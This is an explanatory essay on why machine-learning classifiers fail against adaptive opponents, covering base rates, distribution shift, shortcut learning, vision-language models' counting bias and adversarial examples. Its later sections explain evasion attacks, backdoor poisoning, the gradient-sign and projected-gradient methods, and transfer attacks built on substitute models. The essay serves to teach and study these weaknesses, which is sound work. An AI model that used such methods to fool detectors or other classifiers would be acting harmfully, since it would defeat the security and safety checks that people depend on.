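# Why machine-learning classifiers fail against opponents who adapt and deceive

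## What does a classifier's accuracy figure promise?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, usually with a score. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners and software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Programmers collect inputs whose class is already known, label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, rather than writing the rules by hand. This method has been very successful, but it has two well-known weaknesses. The examples may contain patterns that have little to do with the class, and later inputs may differ from the examples. Spammers, malware authors and armies under observation have strong reasons to make them differ. Researchers call the study of deliberate attacks on such systems adversarial machine learning.

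Developers usually sum up a classifier with a single figure, its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it sorts correctly. What that figure covers depends on how the classifier reaches an answer and where the test inputs came from.

### From examples to a threshold

The Perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1957, is one of the oldest learned classifiers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a machine with 400 photosensors that read an image of 20 by 20 pixels. The brightness of each pixel was a feature, meaning a measured property of the input used in the calculation. The machine multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results to get a score. If the score was above zero, the image went into one class, otherwise into the other. Whenever the machine got a training example wrong, it shifted the weights a little to correct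 the mistake. A modern neural network has far more weights and computes intermediate features of its own, but a two-class version still ends by comparing a score with a threshold.

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with 400 dimensions, one for each pixel. The points whose score is exactly at the threshold form a surface called the decision boundary. Training moves this surface to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. The boundary also extends into regions far from any example, where there is no data to check whether its position is sensible.

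The scores of the two classes almost always overlap. In a detector for military vehicles in road traffic, for example, a civilian lorry under a green tarpaulin may score higher than an army truck half hidden by a tree, and then no threshold classifies both correctly. The hit rate is the share of true targets that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the operator gets fewer false alarms but more misses. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies is called a "receiver operating characteristic" because the theory grew out of work on radar receivers.

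Better statistics will not remove the trade-off between hits and false alarms. Hardt and Recht prove Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's result that, for any limit on the false-alarm rate, the rule with the highest hit rate applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the measurement is if the vehicle is military than if it is civilian. Even this rule generally loses hits when the limit is lowered. Improving both of its rates at once requires a more informative measurement, such as one from a sharper camera or a second sensor.

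### A hundred military vehicles among ten thousand

In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles on a road are military, and a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of the 293 flags, about 32%, are correct.

The accuracy figure does not show this. The detector correctly classifies 95 military and 9,702 civilian vehicles, for an accuracy of 98%. A program that never flagged anything would correctly classify all 9,900 civilian vehicles and score 99%.

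If *p* is the share of military vehicles in the traffic, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The share of flags that are right depends on the road's *p* as well as the detector's *h* and *f*. With the same detector, 98% of flags are right on a road where half the traffic is military, but fewer than 5% are right on a road with 10 military vehicles in 10,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that when targets are rare, flags become unreliable once the expected false ones are about as numerous as the expected true ones, and nearly worthless when the false ones far outnumber the true. The road detector's flags are already unreliable by this standard, with 198 expected false flags and 95 expected true ones.

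Statisticians call overlooking *p* the base-rate fallacy, and specialists commit it too. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. With one attack per hundred harmless events, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious computer commands, run on a live stream from many machines, produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. The paper attributes the excess to the base rate and warns that tuning the detector to remove it would risk missing real attacks. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson had made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection in 2000. According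 to Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most learned intrusion detectors still raised a false alarm on roughly one harmless event in a hundred.

The road detector is still useful. It narrows 10,000 vehicles down to 293, and a flagged vehicle is 32 times as likely to be military as one picked at random. This saves a lot of work if an analyst looks at all 293 before anyone acts. Without that check, a person who acts on a flag will target a civilian two times out of three.

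Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers together. Suppose that the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, with the two curves just far enough apart to give the 95% and 2% above. Then the same detector could also run at a looser or a stricter setting:

| Threshold | Military flagged | Military missed | Civilian flagged | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
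| Loose | 99 | 1 | 840 | 11% | 92% |
| As above | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% | 98% |
| Strict | 73 | 27 | 10 | 88% | 99.6% |

Accuracy is highest in the row where the classifier misses 27 military vehicles, because accuracy counts a missed military vehicle and a wrongly flagged lorry as equal mistakes, and there are many more lorries. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

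### Held-out tests

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set, which is labelled data they set aside before training begins. They don't score it on its training examples because a program could memorise those. The test set gives a good estimate of what the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as the error one would see on an endless stream of further examples from the same source. If a classifier gets 98% of 10,000 independently drawn test inputs right, sampling theory gives that figure a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

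This holds only if the developers leave the test set alone. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading computer-security conferences and found at least some "data snooping" in 73% of them, meaning that information unavailable in real use had leaked into training or tuning. Careful developers can mostly avoid this mistake.

The condition that is harder to meet is that inputs in deployment follow the same distribution, meaning the same range and mix, as the training examples. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) states this assumption explicitly, and the accuracy estimate concerns only inputs from that distribution. The test set cannot check the assumption, because it comes from the same collection as the training set. If nobody photographed trucks in snow, neither set contains such pictures. Often nobody can say exactly what the assumption requires.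 *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study that built a fresh test set for a well-known image collection, points out that researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution their data came from.

Arp and colleagues measured how much the choice of data source can matter. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the share missed more than quadrupled. Part of the reason was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class.

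A classifier's accuracy is an average over one distribution of inputs, so it can hide much lower accuracy in some conditions. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times reported these figures in 2026 from Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024, so they may no longer describe the system. A gap like this is worth looking for behind any accuracy figure, because an opposing army can exploit it, for example by waiting for fog before it moves.

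### Three ways the assumption breaks

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained on. It can happen without an opponent, when the world or the equipment changes. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to the Defense One story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its stated confidence was 90%, so it was also poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right. This is an officer's remark about a test, not a published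 evaluation, but it is a clear case of brittleness, because only the view of the missiles had changed.

Shifts that no opponent causes are perhaps not very worrying in most settings. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concedes that traditional deployed systems have often violated the assumption "with only modest harm". That seems plausible, since many changes come gradually and developers can collect new data and retrain.

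An opponent can interfere with a classifier by hiding real things or displaying false ones. In the Air Force Times article on Maven, Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagine a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading its crews to shoot at their own side. They adapted the story from a real event in which people made the mistake without such a system.

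On the illustrative road, hiding trucks and displaying decoys can have the same effect on the share of flags that are right. Suppose netting and paint bring the hit rate down to 50%. The detector now flags 50 military vehicles and the usual 198 civilian ones, so about 20% of flags are right. Suppose instead the opponent leaves the trucks as they are and parks 200 decoys along the road, which the detector flags as readily as real trucks. That adds 190 false flags, and again about 20% of flags are right. But the detector misses 50 military vehicles in the first case and only 5 in the second, so hiding also makes an unflagged vehicle more likely to be military.

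An opponent can aim his changes at a classifier's weaknesses, which matters more than how large the changes are. If a classifier misses 5 of 100 trucks in a test, that 5% is an average over trucks that arrived in whatever state they happened to be in. An opponent who finds out what the 5 missed trucks had in common can try to give it to the other 95. A weakness that ordinary traffic rarely exposes could then cause a miss every time. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of inputs built to make classifiers err, notes that common techniques for reducing the effect of natural shifts do not help against such inputs.

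An enemy can influence the conditions in which a classifier is used, so accuracy under expected conditions is a weaker basis for trust than it sounds. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, accepts accurate and repeatable results under a system's "expected conditions of use" as a basis for trust, and considers this sufficient for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles. It argues that operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong, but they can do this only when they have time to check and the error comes to light.

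### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Hiding a truck and displaying a false one are both evasion attacks, in which the opponent alters the inputs to a finished classifier. In *Evasion Attacks*, a brief from Sandia National Laboratories, Farrell (2023) stresses that the model is already fixed, so the attacker can only change its inputs. An attacker can do this digitally, by altering pixel values in an image file, or physically, by sticking tape on a road sign, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. Waltzman and Szayna mention an experiment in which just rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

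Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the finished classifier is faulty from the start. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the backdoor attack, a variety that involves tampering both during training and in use. The attacker plants training examples that contain a particular pattern, then later adds the same pattern to a real input to trigger the error. Poisoning usually requires some access to the developer's data, but perhaps less than one would think. A 2023 US National Academies report on testing Air Force AI lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the possible ways to corrupt both training and operational data. For example, an army that knows a rival is photographing its exercises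 can use these methods to influence what the rival's classifier learns.

How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the design but not the trained weights.

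An attacker who can query the classifier has a large advantage. A spammer can open an account with the mail provider, send himself fifty versions of a message and keep the one that reaches his inbox. An army facing a drone's vision system normally can't test it this way, so it has to guess what the system recognises from what draws fire, or practise on a substitute model of its own.

Arp and colleagues advise developers to test against white-box attacks where possible, following an old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed, they found the treatment of possible attackers at least partly inadequate. White-box testing is a sound way to find weaknesses, but a successful attack in a laboratory doesn't show whether an army without access to the system could do the same in the field. Nor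 does a failed black-box attack give much assurance once the enemy has captured a working drone.

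## Why does a classifier repeat the biases of its training data?

An attacker who wants to hide a military truck from a classifier needs to know which features the score depends on, and these often differ from the features that make a truck military. Training increases the weight of any feature that helps the classifier match the labels, whether that is a gun mount, a paint colour or the kind of road where the photographer stood. A feature that correlates with the label only because of how people collected the data is just as useful during training, so the classifier learns to use it as a shortcut. Held-out tests don't expose the shortcut, because the feature correlates with the label in the test set too.

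### Green paint

Suppose developers photograph 1,000 military trucks and 1,000 civilian trucks, and 950 of the military trucks but only 50 of the civilian ones are green. A rule that labels green trucks military and all others civilian correctly classifies 95% of the trucks in each class. A rule based on the shape of the cab and load bed correctly classifies only 90% in each class, because trees and dust sometimes hide the shape. A training procedure that had to select one rule would select the colour rule, which would also be more accurate on new photographs from the same source.

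Most classifiers combine many features, but adding shape to colour gives no protection in this example. Green paint is 19 times as common on military trucks as on civilian ones (95% against 5%), and a military shape is 9 times as common (90% against 10%). If the colour and shape rules make their mistakes independently, these likelihood ratios multiply. A green truck with a civilian shape has a combined ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1, and is classified as military. A white truck with a military shape has a ratio of 9/19, or about 0.5, and is classified as civilian. The classification follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so the best possible combination of them gives the same answers as colour alone.

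Now the army paints all its trucks white. The colour rule finds none of the 1,000 military trucks and still flags the 50 green civilian ones, so every flag is wrong. The combined classifier does the same. The shape rule, which looked worse in the test, still finds 900 of the military trucks.

### Twelve datasets and three hospitals

Real datasets have many such regularities. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 photograph collections a picture came from, using 1,000 images from each. Researchers used these collections for object recognition, and most were meant to be as varied as possible. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped images of cars from five of the collections, it still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly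 side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

When car recognisers trained on one collection of pictures were tested on others, their average precision fell from 53.4% to 27.5%. This score reflects both how many cars a recogniser finds and how many of its flags are right. One recogniser could find cars only in its own collection. The pictures without cars were part of the problem, because a collection also determines what a classifier learns to treat as "not a car". Two of the classifiers for people, however, did better on average on other collections, where some of the pictures were easier.

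These collections differed in many ways at once. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) isolated the effect of location by using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. This removes the photographer's habits and keeps each background nearly constant. They trained a classifier for 15 kinds of animal on pictures from 10 sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and at 9 new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The sites were in the same region and had a similar mix of species, so unfamiliar animals probably don't explain the difference.

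Beery and colleagues then cropped the pictures to the animal. This reduced errors at both old and new sites, but the error rate was still 20% at new sites compared with 8% at old ones, a larger relative increase than before cropping. The background can't be the whole explanation. Sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and a crop keeps traces of all three. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes the opposite test, in which other researchers gave a classifier only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture and checked whether it could still identify the object. If it can, something other than the object is giving away the label.

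The closest match to the green trucks comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health and from Indiana University's network. A neural network could tell with more than 99.9% accuracy, from the image alone, whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the National Institutes of Health. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

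In this data, the hospital where an X-ray was taken helps predict whether the patient has pneumonia. The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. On the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861, and a network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the National Institutes of Health. It scored 0.815 in Indiana.

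Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the cases were split evenly, the network scored 0.739 on a pooled test of new pictures from both hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who compared the two networks on the pooled test would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. Still, this is the best evidence here that the shortcut itself lowers performance at a new hospital, because the researchers built the groups to differ only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

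Datasets have become much larger since these experiments. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the naming game with three collections of web images, ranging in size from 12 million to a billion pictures. After training on a million pictures from each, a modern network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning scored 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

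Liu and He checked two ordinary explanations. The network might have picked up traces of image compression, but it still scored about 80% when they blurred all the pictures. It might have memorised individual images, but they tested it on new ones, and a network trained to separate three random samples of the *same* collection did no better than guessing. They say it is still largely unclear which differences the network used. The test has become popular, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses on brain scans, licence plates and data for self-driving cars. A high score shows that a collection has a recognisable signature, but the signature causes misclassification only if it also correlates with the label, as the hospital did in the X-rays.

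### The tank story

Textbooks often illustrate this with a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network does perfectly in tests but fails on a new set of photographs. The photographer had taken all the original tank pictures under cloud and all the others in sunshine, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather instead of detecting tanks.

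This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None traces back to a first-hand report. The earliest printed version in the essay is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who introduce the story as a "legend" and say the tanks were in sunshine. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the source, quotes the same version.

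Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper in 1964 on a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and it mentions no such failure. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The story probably began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, raised at a talk in the 1960s. In a 2013 email, he recalled suggesting that the network being presented had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. As far as anyone knows, nobody checked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that people turned his question into a finding as they retold it. This seems plausible, although the lack of a source doesn't prove that no network ever failed this way.

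A second popular example, the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, is real, but the researchers built it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. In a better example, reported in the same essay, a 2019 study found that an older type of image classifier was recognising horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. During the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most of them took their comparison pictures from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could therefore score well by separating children from adults. The paper warns that this may have inflated the published results, but does not show that any particular network did it.

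### Birds with three legs

Much current work uses vision-language models, which answer plain-language questions about pictures. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and images from the web. Almost every bird in that material has two legs, so a model that recognises a bird can say it has two legs without counting and nearly always be right.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed so that the usual answer was wrong. For example, they added a third leg to a bird and a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they were right only 17% of the time on average, and 76% of their answers described the usual version. On questions about animals' legs they were right 2% of the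 time.

The models mostly detected the extra leg, but this didn't determine their answers. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal signals from the part of the models that processes images, and it got the leg count right 95% of the time. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the usual answer. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

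Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CounterCount* on 16 mostly newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answers of people who saw each picture for a few seconds were right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones.

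When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, the models still gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a third of the time or less when they added parts. An intelligence analyst might ask such a model how many launch tubes a vehicle carries, and if one is missing, the model may well give the number such vehicles normally have.

Newer models have probably improved, but the scores of 17% and 49.5% don't show by how much, because the two tests use different pictures. The 2025 test includes optical illusions and small logos on cars, while the 2026 test mostly involves counting small numbers of clearly visible parts. The 2026 score also comes from multiple-choice questions with four options, but that explains little of the difference, because the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok-4,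 which came out after the five models in their main test, did similarly poorly.

The best model in the 2026 test, Google's Gemma-4-31B, got 64.6% of the altered pictures right. Warning the models that some images had unusual counts raised the average only to 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test without step-by-step reasoning. Turning it on for four open models added about 4 percentage points. They did not try it on the two commercial models, so those models' best performance may be higher than the test showed.

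### Right object, wrong situation

A classifier can misidentify an object, or its user can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct identification. An object's surroundings can cause the first mistake. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial recognition service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water and seashore but no cow. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 vision-language models and two object detectors on pictures whose objects did not fit the setting. Even models with top scores on standard tests missed objects that were present and reported objects that were not. *SpurLens* (2025) searched for the individual cues behind such errors in vision-language models, and its list pairs baby pacifiers with teething toys and graduation caps with diplomas.

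An opponent can exploit this bias to hide real launchers by parking them where launchers are not normally found, or to pass off a poor decoy by putting it where a launcher is very likely to be.

The second mistake can happen even if the classifier is perfect. A detector may correctly identify all sixty army trucks on a road, but the picture may not show whether they are on an exercise or on their way to attack. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about diagnosing pneumonia. A suspicious shadow on an X-ray is necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient, and a doctor also needs the patient's symptoms and history, which the network never received. More pictures of trucks can reduce the first kind of mistake but do little about the second if an exercise and an attack look the same from above. The user then needs a different source of information, such as intercepted orders or the state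 of the field hospitals.

### Does more data solve it?

A common reply is that shortcuts are a problem of small, narrow datasets. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that if a network must tell apart a thousand classes in millions of pictures by thousands of photographers, a shortcut such as measuring brightness will fail on most classes, and training will gradually replace it with something more general. Developers also remove some shortcuts directly by randomly brightening, darkening and cropping their training pictures. The essay concludes that dataset bias is real but exaggerated, and notes that even in the 2011 experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar collections rarely fell to zero.

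An experiment by Liu and He gives some support for this. They trained models on each of six large picture collections separately and on a mixture of all six, keeping the total number of pictures the same. The collections have no common labels, so Liu and He compared the models on a substitute task. The model trained on the mixture had the best average result, but on each collection it did worse than the model trained on that collection alone. The researchers tested this model only on collections that were part of the mixture, so the experiment can't show how well it would do on a seventh.

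More varied training data helps when it weakens the link between the shortcut and the label. Suppose the developers of the truck classifier photograph more units and haulage firms, until only 80% of the military trucks and 20% of the civilian ones are green. Green paint is now 4 times as common on military trucks as on civilian ones, while a military shape is still 9 times as common. The classifier therefore goes by shape whenever the two disagree, and it still finds 90% of the military trucks after the army repaints them. Its test accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%, so a developer who watches only that figure will think the new data made the classifier worse. Adding a million photographs with the old proportions would not have changed the classifier's behaviour.

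Adding a new source can also create a shortcut that neither source contained. Pooling the two hospitals' data did this, because the hospital can help predict the answer only when the data comes from more than one. In Indiana the pooled network scored 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on one hospital each. That may be a real gain, though the margins of error are wide. On the developers' own test the pooled network gained much more, scoring 0.931 against 0.802 and 0.750, but much of that gain came from recognising the hospital.

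Some shortcuts appear in data from every source. Zech and colleagues note that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network could do well in every test and then miss the untreated patient in the emergency department who needs the diagnosis. The three-legged bird is a similar case. Vision-language models already train on some of the largest and most varied datasets that exist. The web has a huge number of bird pictures, but hardly any show a bird with three legs, so more web data would mostly add ordinary birds.

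Developers have to know that a link exists before they can break it on purpose. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those from its emergency department with 100% accuracy, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers discovered this reason only when they went through the images by hand.

A more modest remedy is to collect some labelled data wherever the classifier will be used. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy on wildlife pictures sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region. It recommends using a general animal detector to find the animals, and a species classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures suited to the region. This is sensible for biologists because animals don't change their appearance in response to the software,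 but an army can repaint its trucks again as soon as it suspects that the other side has new photographs.

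## How can a tiny change reverse a classifier's answer?

Classifiers can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input built to make a classifier err, and the best-known ones look identical to the original pictures. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate which changes are most likely to cause an error.

### PDF files, digits and ostriches

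*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that show what kinds of object a file contains. Removing an object could corrupt the file, so the attack only added keywords. One detector was linear, scoring each file by a weighted sum, as the Perceptron did. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it almost always passed a malicious file as harmless once the attack had added 5 to 10 keywords. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these experiments were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors could fail in the same way.

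Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first because small changes to most of the malicious files barely affected the networks' scores, so the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also made each file more like known harmless ones, the attack got past the networks far more often.

They used the same method to make a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7, but a person could see the change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found changes that people could hardly see. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. A change of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), was typically enough to fool AlexNet,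 a leading image classifier of the time. It labelled altered pictures of a temple, a bus and other subjects as ostriches.

Random changes did much less harm than calculated ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### The attacker's problem

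Training uses a number called the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the standard version of the problem as finding

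the *δ* that maximises *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with the size of *δ* no greater than *ε*.

Here *L* is the loss, *x* the original picture, *y* its true class, *δ* the list of changes to the pixels and *ε* the limit on their size. Researchers often measure this size by the largest change to any single pixel. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the total number of keywords added to a file.

Attackers can't try every combination of changes, because even if each of 10,000 pixels could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2^10,000 combinations. Instead, they use the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope shows how fast the loss would rise if its pixel got slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for the weights during training, can also calculate them for the pixels.

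Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It brightens a pixel by *ε* if the slope is positive and darkens it by *ε* if the slope is negative:

*δ* = *ε* × sign(gradient of *L* at *x*).

A change no larger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record made GoogLeNet, another image network, label a photograph differently. With *ε* at 0.25, altered handwritten digits were still readable, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

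The slopes at the original picture may be a poor guide further from it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step attack's error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed between 63% and 69% as the limit on the change rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 grey levels out of 255.

A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The usual version is projected gradient descent, which *Torchattacks* (2020), a guide to a library of attack software, credits to Madry and colleagues. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, and each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes a pixel more than *ε* from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit. Biggio and colleagues' algorithm already moved step by step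 and returned to the limit. The random start helps when the gradient at the original input is close to zero, as it was for many of the PDF files. The search can still get stuck, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

### Ten thousand small changes

A hypothetical linear classifier shows why such small changes can be enough. It scores pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Each pixel's weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a positive score means "military". A picture of one truck scores 1.5, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts into 82% confidence that the truck is military.

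The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the confidence from 82% to 38%, so the classifier now labels the truck civilian. Changing every pixel by 0.02 would lower the confidence to 8%.

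If the attacker had chosen at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The score would typically have moved by only √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth as far. A test with noisy photographs can therefore miss the weakness completely, even if the noise is as strong as the attack.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula, a change of *ε* per pixel can move the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels. More pixels let the attacker add up more small changes, each as hard to see as before. On the Perceptron's 400-pixel images, with the same weights, a change of 0.01 per pixel would move the score by only 0.08. Even with weights five times as large, the score would move by 0.4, too little to hide this truck.

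The slopes of a linear classifier's score are its weights, so they are the same for every picture. The pattern that hides one truck will also lower the score of any other truck by 2, provided no pixel is already fully black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a pattern, with *ε* at 0.25, on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, but people couldn't see what the pattern had to do with either digit.

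### Attacking a substitute

Calculating the gradient requires the classifier's weights, which an army facing an enemy drone normally doesn't have. But adversarial examples built against a substitute model often fool the target classifier too, an effect researchers call transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Images altered to fool the first network fooled it every time, but the second network misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. A third network, with a different layout but trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. An attacker working from a substitute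 network can therefore fool the target more often by making larger changes, and does better with access to the target's training data.

Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes for the PDF detectors on just 100 files, labelled with the target detector's own answers. Attacks built on these substitutes worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. Training on the files' true labels instead gave similar results, so the attacker didn't need to query the target.

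These attackers did have other advantages. They knew which features the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, and their files came from the same source as the detector's training files. An army would have to guess the features and the classifier type, and its photographs of its trucks may look quite different from the images an enemy's sensor produces.

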